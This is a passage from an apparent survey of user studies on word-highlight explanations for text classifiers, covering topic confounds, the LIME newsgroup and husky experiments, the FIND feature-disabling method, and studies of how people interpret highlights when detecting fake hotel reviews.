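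The problem is more basic for a topic, because a text has to be about something. Masking place names, as Borah and colleagues did with translations, leaves other topic words behind, and replacing the topic introduces a new one. If "The flight was late and the gate agent was rude" becomes "The room was not ready and the receptionist was rude", the change in output reflects the effect of air travel compared with hotels, plus any difference between a late flight and an unready room. Trying several replacements, such as trains, parcels and restaurants, helps separate the effect of air travel from that of its replacement.

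Sometimes no replacement preserves the label. Rewriting a story about a funeral as one about a wedding will probably change what the writer felt, so an emotion classifier may be right to change its prediction.

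## User studies: predicting, choosing and correcting a classifier from highlights

Even a faithful highlight is useful only if the reader can act on it. Researchers have tested this by giving people tasks with a correct answer, such as choosing the better of two classifiers, improving a bad one, or predicting a classifier's output.

### Choosing the better of two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell whether posts from 20 Newsgroups came from a Christianity group or an atheism group. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Deleting the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

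To see how well the classifier would do elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second classifier on newsgroup posts from which they had removed many of the words that would not generalize:

| Training posts | Accuracy, held-out posts (%) | Accuracy, web pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 57.3 |
| Cleaned | 88.6 | 69.0 |

Someone who compared only the accuracy on held-out posts would choose the first classifier, which was barely better than guessing on web pages.

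Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion but no training in machine learning then compared the two classifiers. They saw six posts with both classifiers' explanations side by side, each explanation limited to six words, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a greedy method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The software picked the posts either at random or with SP-LIME, which selects posts that together cover many important words. A hundred people took part in each of the four combinations of explanation method and post selection.

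Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in every version, and they did best with LIME combined with SP-LIME's selection. Grassal (2018), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, reads a success rate of about 90% for that combination from Ribeiro and colleagues' graph of the results. Most participants explained that one classifier clearly used more meaningful words.

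*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) reports a similar test with much weaker results. The study compared nine ways of choosing highlights, two of them random, for small convolutional networks. Participants saw a text to which two classifiers had given the same label, with up to three words or phrases highlighted for each classifier, and judged which classifier was more reasonable. The highlighting method scored 1 point for a correct choice if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not. It scored −1 or −0.5 for a wrong choice, and 0 for "no preference".

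One pair of classifiers judged the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The worse one was trained for only one pass through the data and had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the other. The best method averaged 0.07 points, which was not significantly different from the 0.02 for random highlights. LIME averaged −0.02.

The other pair sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. This choice test is the one most like topic confounding, because the worse classifier had learned from narrower topics. For example, all its physics abstracts were about quantum physics. Its F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the other classifier. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants with university training in these or related fields averaged only 0.12 with phrases selected by layer-wise relevance propagation, which was somewhat better than with random words (−0.11)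 or random phrases (−0.12). The advantage came from texts that both classifiers had labeled correctly, where relevance propagation averaged 0.24. On texts that both had labeled wrongly, no method was clearly best.

The results may differ partly because of how many texts each person saw before choosing. If a participant in the newsgroup study had an independent 75% chance of judging each of the six posts correctly and went with the majority, the final choice would be right about 90% of the time. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni scored every text separately, so participants could not improve their accuracy by combining weak evidence from several texts.

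Their participants also reacted to how the explanations looked. They tended to prefer the classifier with more highlighted text, and some rated a classifier lower because its highlighted phrases were oddly cut.

LIME did much better at a different task, in which participants saw only the three highlighted fragments and guessed the predicted class. It averaged about 0.7 on both datasets, while random words averaged less than 0.1. Even on texts the classifier mislabeled, LIME averaged 0.64. It is therefore good at finding words that people associate with the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. Such words make a prediction look justified, but they don't help people much in recognizing a bad classifier.

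### Removing words and switching off features

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to improve the worse newsgroup classifier. Each person saw ten posts with ten highlighted words in each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The software deleted the marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier. In the first round, ten people worked on the original classifier, producing ten new ones. Five new people then worked on each of those, producing 50, and in the third round five more worked on each of the 50, producing 250.

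Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants did not know that those pages existed. Grassal puts the average gain at about 20%. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so making the classifier much better took about 11 minutes along any one path. Participants improved the classifier more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when the posts were chosen randomly, and they removed about 200 words per path rather than 157. They largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half selected 174 of the 200 words, and all selected 68.

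Deleting words is harder to apply to neural classifiers, which can recognize the same pattern in many different phrases. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) instead let people switch off parts of the network. Its convolutional networks had 30 internal features, each responding to phrases of two to four words. For each feature, ten crowdworkers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most and chose the class those phrases fitted. If the majority's choice did not match the class the feature supported, the software switched the feature off and retrained the last layer.

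They tried this on the same newsgroup posts and web pages. The votes switched off about 14 of the 30 features. Average F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages, which reduced the gap from 12 points to 3. Many of the prominent words for atheism had been people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider".

The benefit was smaller for a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of clothes, shoes and jewelry. Crowdworkers switched off six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which were common in positive reviews. This improved the average score on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products only slightly, because most of the classifier's features were already relevant to sentiment.

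Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried to reduce gender bias. In a classifier that used short biographies to distinguish surgeons from nurses, they switched off about 11 features based on participants' votes. A measure of how much the false-negative rate differed by gender fell from 0.338 to 0.149, and the same measure for false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163. The instructions had told participants not to treat gender words as evidence, so they knew which shortcut to look for.

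The same procedure increased gender bias on the abusive-tweet dataset, which contains the tweets about football commentators. Crowdworkers switched off 12 features but kept many that responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, because these phrases looked relevant to the task. When a single annotator switched off all 18 features that involved a gender word, the bias fell, but the F1 score also fell by 4%. A topic word can cause the same problem if it usually appears next to genuine evidence. For example, a feature that responds to "rude gate agent" would look like a good sign of a complaint, even if it also made the classifier rely on air travel.

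Checking a larger network this way would take far more work. BERT has 768 features before its final layer, and one feature may respond to several unrelated patterns, some useful and some harmful.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on new texts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The text classifier classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and was 81% accurate.

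In one version of the test, participants studied 16 sentences with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new sentences. They then studied the same 16 sentences with explanations added and repeated the test. In the other version, they saw a sentence with its prediction and predicted the classifier's output on an edited copy, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal included as many wrong predictions as right ones, so participants could not do well by judging the sentiment themselves.

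Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on text. The table shows how much that changed, for both versions of the test combined:

| Explanation | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | −8.6 to 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | −7.7 to 11.1 |
| A similar training example | 3.7 | −6.0 to 13.4 |
| Edits that would change the prediction | −1.9 | −15.2 to 11.3 |
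| All four combined | 3.8 | −7.3 to 14.9 |

None of these changes was significant. The intervals include a gain of 10 points for every method, so the study does not show that explanations are useless for text. The same design did detect a benefit of 11.3 points from LIME on tables of personal data used to predict income.

One edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction changed from positive to negative. LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04. These weights describe the effect of removing a word, not of replacing it with a negative word such as "devoid", so low weights don't imply that the edit would have little effect. After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

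Participants rated LIME's explanations of text 4.78 out of 7 on average, the highest of any method. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the classifier's output better when they rated an explanation higher. A developer who asks users whether the highlights make sense may therefore learn little about whether the highlights help users predict the output.

Some researchers now replace human participants with large language models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how a question-answering model would respond to an altered question. Highlighted words barely helped or made its predictions slightly worse, apparently because single words lacked context. Such tests need the precaution Hase and Bansal took, because Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that when the classes have meaningful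 names, a language model can score well by classifying the text itself and ignoring the explanation.

### Guessing and editing predictions about hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues used the task of recognizing fake hotel reviews, which people find hard even without having to understand a classifier. Ott, Choi and colleagues introduced the original dataset in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). They took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels and treated them as genuine, after excluding first-time reviewers to lower the risk of fakes. For the same hotels, they paid 400 crowdworkers a dollar each to write a fake positive review, as if their boss in the hotel's marketing department had asked for one. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) describes a later addition of 800 negative reviews,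 half genuine and half fake.

Three students who judged 160 of the original reviews were right 53% to 62% of the time, while Ott and colleagues' best classifier reached 89.8%. The word it associated most strongly with fake reviews was "chicago". Other signs of a fake review were "my husband", "vacation" and "luxury", while "bathroom", "floor" and "small" pointed to genuine reviews. Ott and colleagues always tested on hotels absent from the training data, but those hotels were also in Chicago, so the test could not show how much accuracy the classifier would lose in another city.

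Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a BERT classifier on part of the combined set of 1,600 reviews, kept the rest for validation and testing, and recruited 173 crowdworkers. Each participant worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews, so that they would not have to remember what they had learned for long. For every review, they did two things:

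1. They guessed whether the classifier had labeled it genuine or fake.
2. They had up to three minutes to edit it so that the classifier became less confident or changed its label. The edits were not allowed to change the experience that the review described. Replacing "My husband and I" with "We" was fine, but adding a complaint about the staff was not.

The classifier's output updated as participants typed. On training reviews, most groups also saw highlights, which appeared after the guess and changed with each edit. Test reviews had no highlights, so these results measured what participants had learned about the classifier. A control group never saw explanations.

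None of the explanations significantly improved guessing. For BERT, the control group was right 57.1% of the time, and the groups with explanations between 55.7% and 60.5%.

Editing produced clearer differences. The table gives the share of reviews on which participants changed BERT's label, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The last column is an estimate that adjusts for participants having seen different test reviews.

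| Explanation on training reviews | Training reviews flipped (%) | Test reviews flipped (%) | Difference from control on test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 15.0 (11.6 to 18.8) | 12.4 (7.6 to 18.1) | |
| LIME | 14.4 (10.5 to 19.5) | 7.7 (4.4 to 11.3) | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6 (19.4 to 28.0) | 13.6 (8.2 to 19.3) | 1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| Linear student's highlights | 32.2 (27.1 to 37.3) | 21.3 (15.7 to 27.4) | 7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) |
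| Linear student's highlights and word lists | 40.6 (32.0 to 49.6) | 31.6 (23.2 to 40.8) | 18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) |

The linear student is a simple model trained to copy BERT's predictions. On test reviews, only its highlights and word lists together were significantly better than no explanation. Its highlights alone may have helped, but the interval includes zero. LIME did worse than the control, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Integrated gradients helped significantly while people could see the highlights, but the benefit disappeared without them.

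The participants did pay attention to the highlights. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with the 20% expected if participants had chosen words at random. This was the highest share of any method. However, edits to words highlighted by LIME lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student.

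The word lists probably helped because they named 20 words for each class that participants could insert into any review, whereas highlights mark only words already in the review. On test reviews, 18% of insertions contained a listed word, even though participants could no longer see the lists. A list also describes the classifier as a whole, so what people learn from it is more likely to apply to other reviews.

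### Why highlights helped with newsgroups but not with hotel reviews

Unfaithful highlights cannot be the only reason for the poor results on hotel reviews. For the logistic regression, Arora and colleagues highlighted words by their actual coefficients. Participants who saw these highlights guessed the classifier's predictions correctly 54.5% of the time, not significantly more than the control group's 53.1%. On training reviews, they flipped 36.7% of its predictions, while the control group flipped 8.2%. On test reviews, they flipped 16.0% and the control group 15.0%. Participants could use accurate highlights to choose which words to change in the review in front of them, but did not learn enough from them to predict the classifier or change its label later.

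To guess a label, a participant also has to remember the direction and rough size of many weights and add them up. In the newsgroup study, people only had to decide which of two classifiers used more sensible words, and they could see both. Ribeiro and colleagues' participants also knew enough about religion to recognize that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Few people know whether an honest traveler is more likely to write "bathroom" or "vacation", so the highlights in the reviews gave participants no obvious error to find. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports that people sometimes make up explanations for such words, often incorrect ones.

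An experiment with images supports the idea that an obviously irrelevant feature is easy to spot. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which all the wolves, but none of the huskies, stood in snow. They showed 27 machine learning graduate students and professors its predictions on ten images, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. No group saw the images twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look.

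In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, by contrast, people rated a single model, and heat maps did not lead them to reject a model that relied on spurious cues. This suggests that having a second classifier to compare also matters. But no study described here varied only the comparison or only the obviousness of the words, so their separate effects are unknown.

Some topic words are easier to recognize as confounds than others. A reader might quickly question why "Nicaragua" should indicate translation, but "flight" fits into a complaint about an airline. The newsgroup results are therefore better evidence of how well readers can spot place names and message headers than of how well they can spot a topic that sounds relevant to the task.

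### How often a highlight misleads

All these studies measure how well people do a task, not how often highlights mislead them. To measure that, researchers would need to know what the classifier relies on, ask people what they conclude from a highlight, and count the false conclusions. They would also need a comparison group that sees no highlights. If 30 of 100 people who saw "flight" highlighted wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on that word, and 10 of 100 people in the comparison group did too, the highlight would account for about 20 of the 30 errors.

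Task success cannot replace this figure. In the newsgroup study, a few participants chose a classifier for arbitrary reasons, and some of them may have been right by luck. In the hotel study, a participant might learn that BERT relied on "my husband" but fail to find enough other words to change its label.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's results show how easily one can mistake other influences for the effect of a highlight. In their third task, participants saw fragments for and against an uncertain prediction, along with the predicted class and its probability, and guessed the true class. When the prediction was wrong, LIME averaged −0.45 on Amazon reviews, so people mostly accepted the classifier's wrong prediction. But random highlights averaged −0.43 for words and −0.55 for phrases, so the displayed prediction probably misled people, rather than the choice of words.

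Ribeiro and colleagues measured mistaken trust with simulated users. They labeled a quarter of the words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user judged whether each prediction was trustworthy from the explanation alone. Across two datasets and four types of classifier, the F1 score for recognizing trustworthy predictions was between 91.8 and 96.7 with LIME, compared with less than 15 with random explanations. The simulated user knew exactly which words to distrust and calculated their effect without error, so these scores measure LIME's explanations, not how people would interpret them.

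Two recent studies measured the rate of mistaken trust in people, though not for word highlights:

- In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants first made their own choice and then saw an AI suggestion with an explanation. Wrong suggestions misled 32.3% of those with experience of AI and 40.2% of those without. For people without experience, explanations in the form of text had the highest rate, 73.3%.
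- *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of answers that users judged correct but that were actually wrong. The rate was very high when the explanation only supported a language model's answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against.

No study up to 2026 appears to report a comparable rate for word highlights. The rates for AI suggestions and answers are not a substitute, because they measure whether people believe an output. For example, an auditor may see that a complaint classifier has mislabeled a message and still be wrong about which word or topic caused the mistake.

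## User studies: how people interpret a highlighted topic word

Ott and colleagues' classifier associated "Chicago" more strongly than any other word with fake reviews of Chicago hotels. A highlight on the word is faithful if the classifier gives it a large weight, but most readers can't see what naming a city has to do with lying. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) explain in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* that people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. The word reflects that habit only in reviews of Chicago hotels. In a review of a New York hotel, the reviewer may just be comparing the stay with another trip.

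### Do highlights help people spot fake reviews?

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, whereas Arora and colleagues asked people to guess the classifier's label. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier on 80% of the reviews, and it was 87% accurate on the other 320. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews.

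The heat map marked the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue. It did not show whether a word pointed to "fake" or "genuine", because that would have given away the classifier's label. On its own, the heat map raised accuracy only slightly. The label helped much more:

| Help shown | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1 |
| Predicted label | 61.9 |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7 |
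| Label and heat map | 72.5 |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6 |

The heat map added 10.6 points to the effect of the label, mostly because people followed the label more often. Participants who saw both agreed with the classifier 78.7% of the time. Given the classifier's accuracy, this implies they accepted about 79% of its correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones, so the highlights did little to help them recognize its mistakes.

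Highlighting random words also made people follow the label more often, with 73.4% agreement. Agreement was significantly higher with the real heat map, so the map conveyed some information, but much of its effect did not depend on which words it marked.

### Teaching people the classifier's patterns

Lai and colleagues then tested whether a tutorial would make the highlights more useful. Some participants read guidelines drawn from research papers. One guideline was that genuine reviews say more about the hotel's layout. Others studied ten training reviews with highlights, and one group did both. The first experiment had 480 participants, split evenly among five tutorial groups and a control group.

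People who had a tutorial but no further help were about 60% accurate. Only the guidelines and a random selection of examples led to significantly higher accuracy than no tutorial. Two of the 480 participants beat the classifier on their 20 reviews, but 73.8% of those who had a tutorial called it useful.

In a second experiment with 480 people, everyone had a tutorial and most also had help while judging. Highlights in a single color made no significant difference. Highlights in red for "fake" and green for "genuine" raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding the predicted label did not significantly improve on that. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the two colors partly reveal the predicted label. A reader who sees seven red words and three green ones can guess the prediction without knowing why any of the words matter.

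A third experiment, again with 480 people, compared highlights from the linear classifier with LIME and attention highlights for BERT. BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier (90.9% against 86.3%), but people did best with the linear classifier's highlights, followed by LIME's and then attention's. Attention scores have no direction, so the attention group saw only one color, which may partly explain its poor result.

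All three experiments used reviews of the same Chicago hotels for training and testing. A participant who memorized "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review would have done well, although the rule would fail for hotels in another city.

### Guessing why a word matters

Before these experiments, Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering graduate students as they worked through a tutorial. The twelve who saw examples with highlighted words were all confused about why those words pointed to one label or the other, and made up reasons to help themselves remember. Seven relied on memorized words or simple pattern matching when they judged new reviews.

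*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* reports the same confusion among all eight participants in a lab study. For each review, they saw a classifier's label and highlighted words, and tried to work out how the two were connected. Their guesses often conflicted with one another's, and some participants ignored the highlights when they could not find a reason for them.

The researchers' remedy was to have large language models propose reasons, which they then tested:

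1. They trained a logistic regression on ten overlapping portions of the Chicago reviews and kept the 30 words that were among the most predictive every time.
2. They asked four language models what writing habits might explain these words. This produced nine conjectures, including that fake reviews often name prominent places or brands.
3. They had the language models classify the Chicago reviews with and without the conjectures. The conjectures raised accuracy by 2 to 4.5 points.
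4. They tested whether the conjectures also helped to classify 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles.

The third step is not an independent test, because the 30 words came from the same reviews. The fourth step is a better one. The researchers needed a number for how well each review $r$ fitted each conjecture $p$, so they asked how likely a language model would be to write that review if told to write one with that habit:

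$$P(r\mid p)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid p,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the words of the review. They trained three classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on the other cities:

| Information used | Accuracy | Share of fakes found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.740 | 0.596 | 0.696 |
| Conjectures only | 0.717 | 0.858 | 0.752 |
| Both | 0.779 | 0.667 | 0.751 |

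With the conjectures alone, people identified far more of the fake reviews but wrongly flagged more genuine ones, so their F1 score was higher and their accuracy lower. Showing the conjectures alongside the words led to about 19 more correct answers out of 480 than showing the words alone.

Even this gain might not come from the conjectures' content. Every additional word makes the product in the formula smaller, so all nine scores also depend on a review's length and how predictable its wording is. Comparing these results with those from nine irrelevant conjectures would show how much length and predictability contributed.

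A further test suggests that merely plausible conjectures can reduce accuracy. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 classified 66.9% of the Chicago reviews correctly without conjectures, 69.6% with conjectures based on predictive words, and 59.9% with conjectures it had made from general knowledge alone.

A conjecture that passes such tests describes the data, not the classifier. A word-counting classifier trained only on Chicago reviews can give weight to "Chicago" without having learned that naming the city is suspicious. If someone replaced "Chicago" with "Houston" in a review, the review would still name a city, but the weight on "Chicago" would no longer affect the output. "The classifier flags reviews that name the city" would therefore be a wrong explanation of a correct highlight. The researchers treat the conjectures as hypotheses, not as faithful explanations.

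When the eight participants saw the conjectures, they began to think about patterns instead of single words. Seven accepted only the conjectures that fitted their own ideas about fake reviews. This kept them from trusting the conjectures blindly, but it could also lead them to reject a real but unfamiliar pattern.

### Words that seem to point the wrong way

Some highlighted words appear to contradict the label. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that "problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems". "Fit" predicted a negative review, because people seldom mention fit unless the product fits badly.

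The study recruited 300 people, 50 for each of six conditions, and showed each person four highlighted topic words. Participants judged whether each word pointed to positive or negative reviews, described situations in which people would use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Without help, they got the direction right half the time, no better than guessing. Only 25% of answers got the direction right and also accepted the word as evidence.

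Qu and colleagues tested three kinds of help, separately and in combination:

- A pie chart showed how many reviews with the word were positive and how many were negative. It improved judgments of direction and made people more willing to accept the word as evidence, but it did not significantly help them describe valid situations.
- Example reviews helped people describe valid situations but did not significantly improve judgments of direction.
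- Short phrases from the reviews, such as "without any problems", helped with both.

People did best with the pie chart and either examples or phrases. With the pie chart alone, they could thus come to believe that a word was predictive without seeing why.

This kind of persuasion is risky for an auditor. Qu and colleagues counted "yes" as the correct answer to whether the system should use a word, because removing any of the words made the classifier significantly less accurate. But removing a topic shortcut can also lower accuracy. In the newsgroup data, "Posting" was an excellent predictor of the atheism group, and a pie chart would have made it look like legitimate evidence.

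### How a word's appearance affects its perceived importance

People may also misjudge how important a highlighted word is before they consider what it means. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with words colored in shades of red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The software had chosen the shades at random, so a word's length or meaning gave no clue to its score.

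Two more studies tested whether the results generalize. One used a fact-checking task with 25 German speakers, and the other used colors based on integrated gradients with 60 people. Word length affected ratings in all three studies. In the first of the three, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell, so "Chicago", with seven letters, is close to the length people rated highest.

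*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with Wikipedia sentences and added the color of the neighboring words as a factor. Sixty-four people saw random colors and 36 saw colors based on SHAP. The table gives F statistics for the two experiments with random colors in English. A larger F means stronger evidence that a factor affects ratings, but F does not measure how many points the ratings change.

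| Factor | Review sentences | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own color | 728.9 | 580.9 |
| Word length | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| Position of the sentence in the session | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| Rank of the color within the sentence | 4.4 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Strength of the word's sentiment | 1.6 | not tested |
| Color of an unrelated word to the left | not tested | 1.5 |
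| Color of a word to the left in the same phrase | not tested | 0.5 |

Color was by far the strongest influence, so people broadly read the highlights as intended. The other influences could matter when two words have similar scores. In the first study, people gave words with strong positive or negative sentiment higher ratings than neutral words of the same color. If a complaint classifier gave "flight" and "awful" equal scores, readers might underestimate "flight". The sentiment effect did not reappear with integrated gradients.

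Some participants also treated very light colors as no color. When ten interchangeable topic words share the credit for a prediction, each gets a faint highlight, so these readers might miss the topic entirely.

People rated a word as more important when it was next to a dark word from the same phrase, as with "York" after a dark "New", and less important when the dark word was outside the phrase. With SHAP colors, however, only the word to the right in the same phrase had a significant effect. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because neighboring words have related SHAP scores. The evidence that neighbors matter is fair, but it is not enough to predict how they will affect a particular highlight.

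Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections with the 60 people in their third study. Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, probably because every word had the same space for its bar. The other correction darkened words that people were likely to underrate and lightened those they were likely to overrate, based on the results of the first study. This removed the effect of a sentence's position in the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. Neither correction removed most of the other effects. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words, but did not test an alternative.

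### Why a preference for sentences does not show understanding

Full sentences might confuse people less than single words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake product reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long or promotional ones. The researchers then put these criteria into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and explained its decisions in those terms.

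They then showed 166 people six reviews, each with ChatGPT's explanation beside a version with highlighted words. Participants rated ChatGPT's explanations as more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy and persuasive than the highlighted words, and as more helpful for making a decision.

The two explanations described different classifiers. ChatGPT's sentences were about its own label, while the highlights came from a different model through layer-wise relevance propagation. The prompt also asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and people may have preferred the sentences because they drew on ideas that ordinary readers already had. If the classifier had relied on a topic word, a sentence about promotional language would have hidden that shortcut.

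The study also did not test what participants had understood. Their ratings of understandability correlated at 0.99 with satisfaction and at 0.97 with trust, which suggests they were mostly expressing one overall opinion. Hase and Bansal had already found no evidence that people predicted a classifier's output better when they rated its explanation higher. ChatGPT classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not test whether ChatGPT's sentences would have persuaded people to accept a wrong label.

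### Four ways to misread a correct highlight

One error is to invent a reason for the highlight. In the first study by Schuff and colleagues, a participant saw "it" highlighted in dark red in the phrase "took care of it" and concluded that the AI was judging the word by itself, but the color was random. Readers can invent reasons for a highlighted topic word in the same way, which may make a shortcut look legitimate.

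People also generalize from one text. One of the practice reviews in Lai and Tan's study was a fake with many highlights on "my", and a participant then looked for "my" and "I" in other reviews. That rule happened to work for these hotel reviews. But in Qu and colleagues' data, "minutes" was a sign of a positive review for car products, which people install in minutes, and of a negative review for pet products, which break in minutes. Someone who had seen the word highlighted in reviews of only one product type would have learned a rule that was wrong for the other.

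A reader can also mistake a classifier's reliance on a word for a fact about the world. One student whom Lai and colleagues interviewed recited that "I" is deceptive and "Chicago" is deceptive, as if the words themselves were signs of lying. The classifier's weights show only that these words helped separate two sets of reviews of 20 hotels in one city.

The opposite error is to dismiss a real cue because it looks odd. One participant in Schuff and colleagues' study rated a period highlighted in red only 3 out of 7, unsure why punctuation would be important. If auditors react the same way to a topic word, one who rightly thinks "Chicago" should not count as evidence of a fake review may wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use it.
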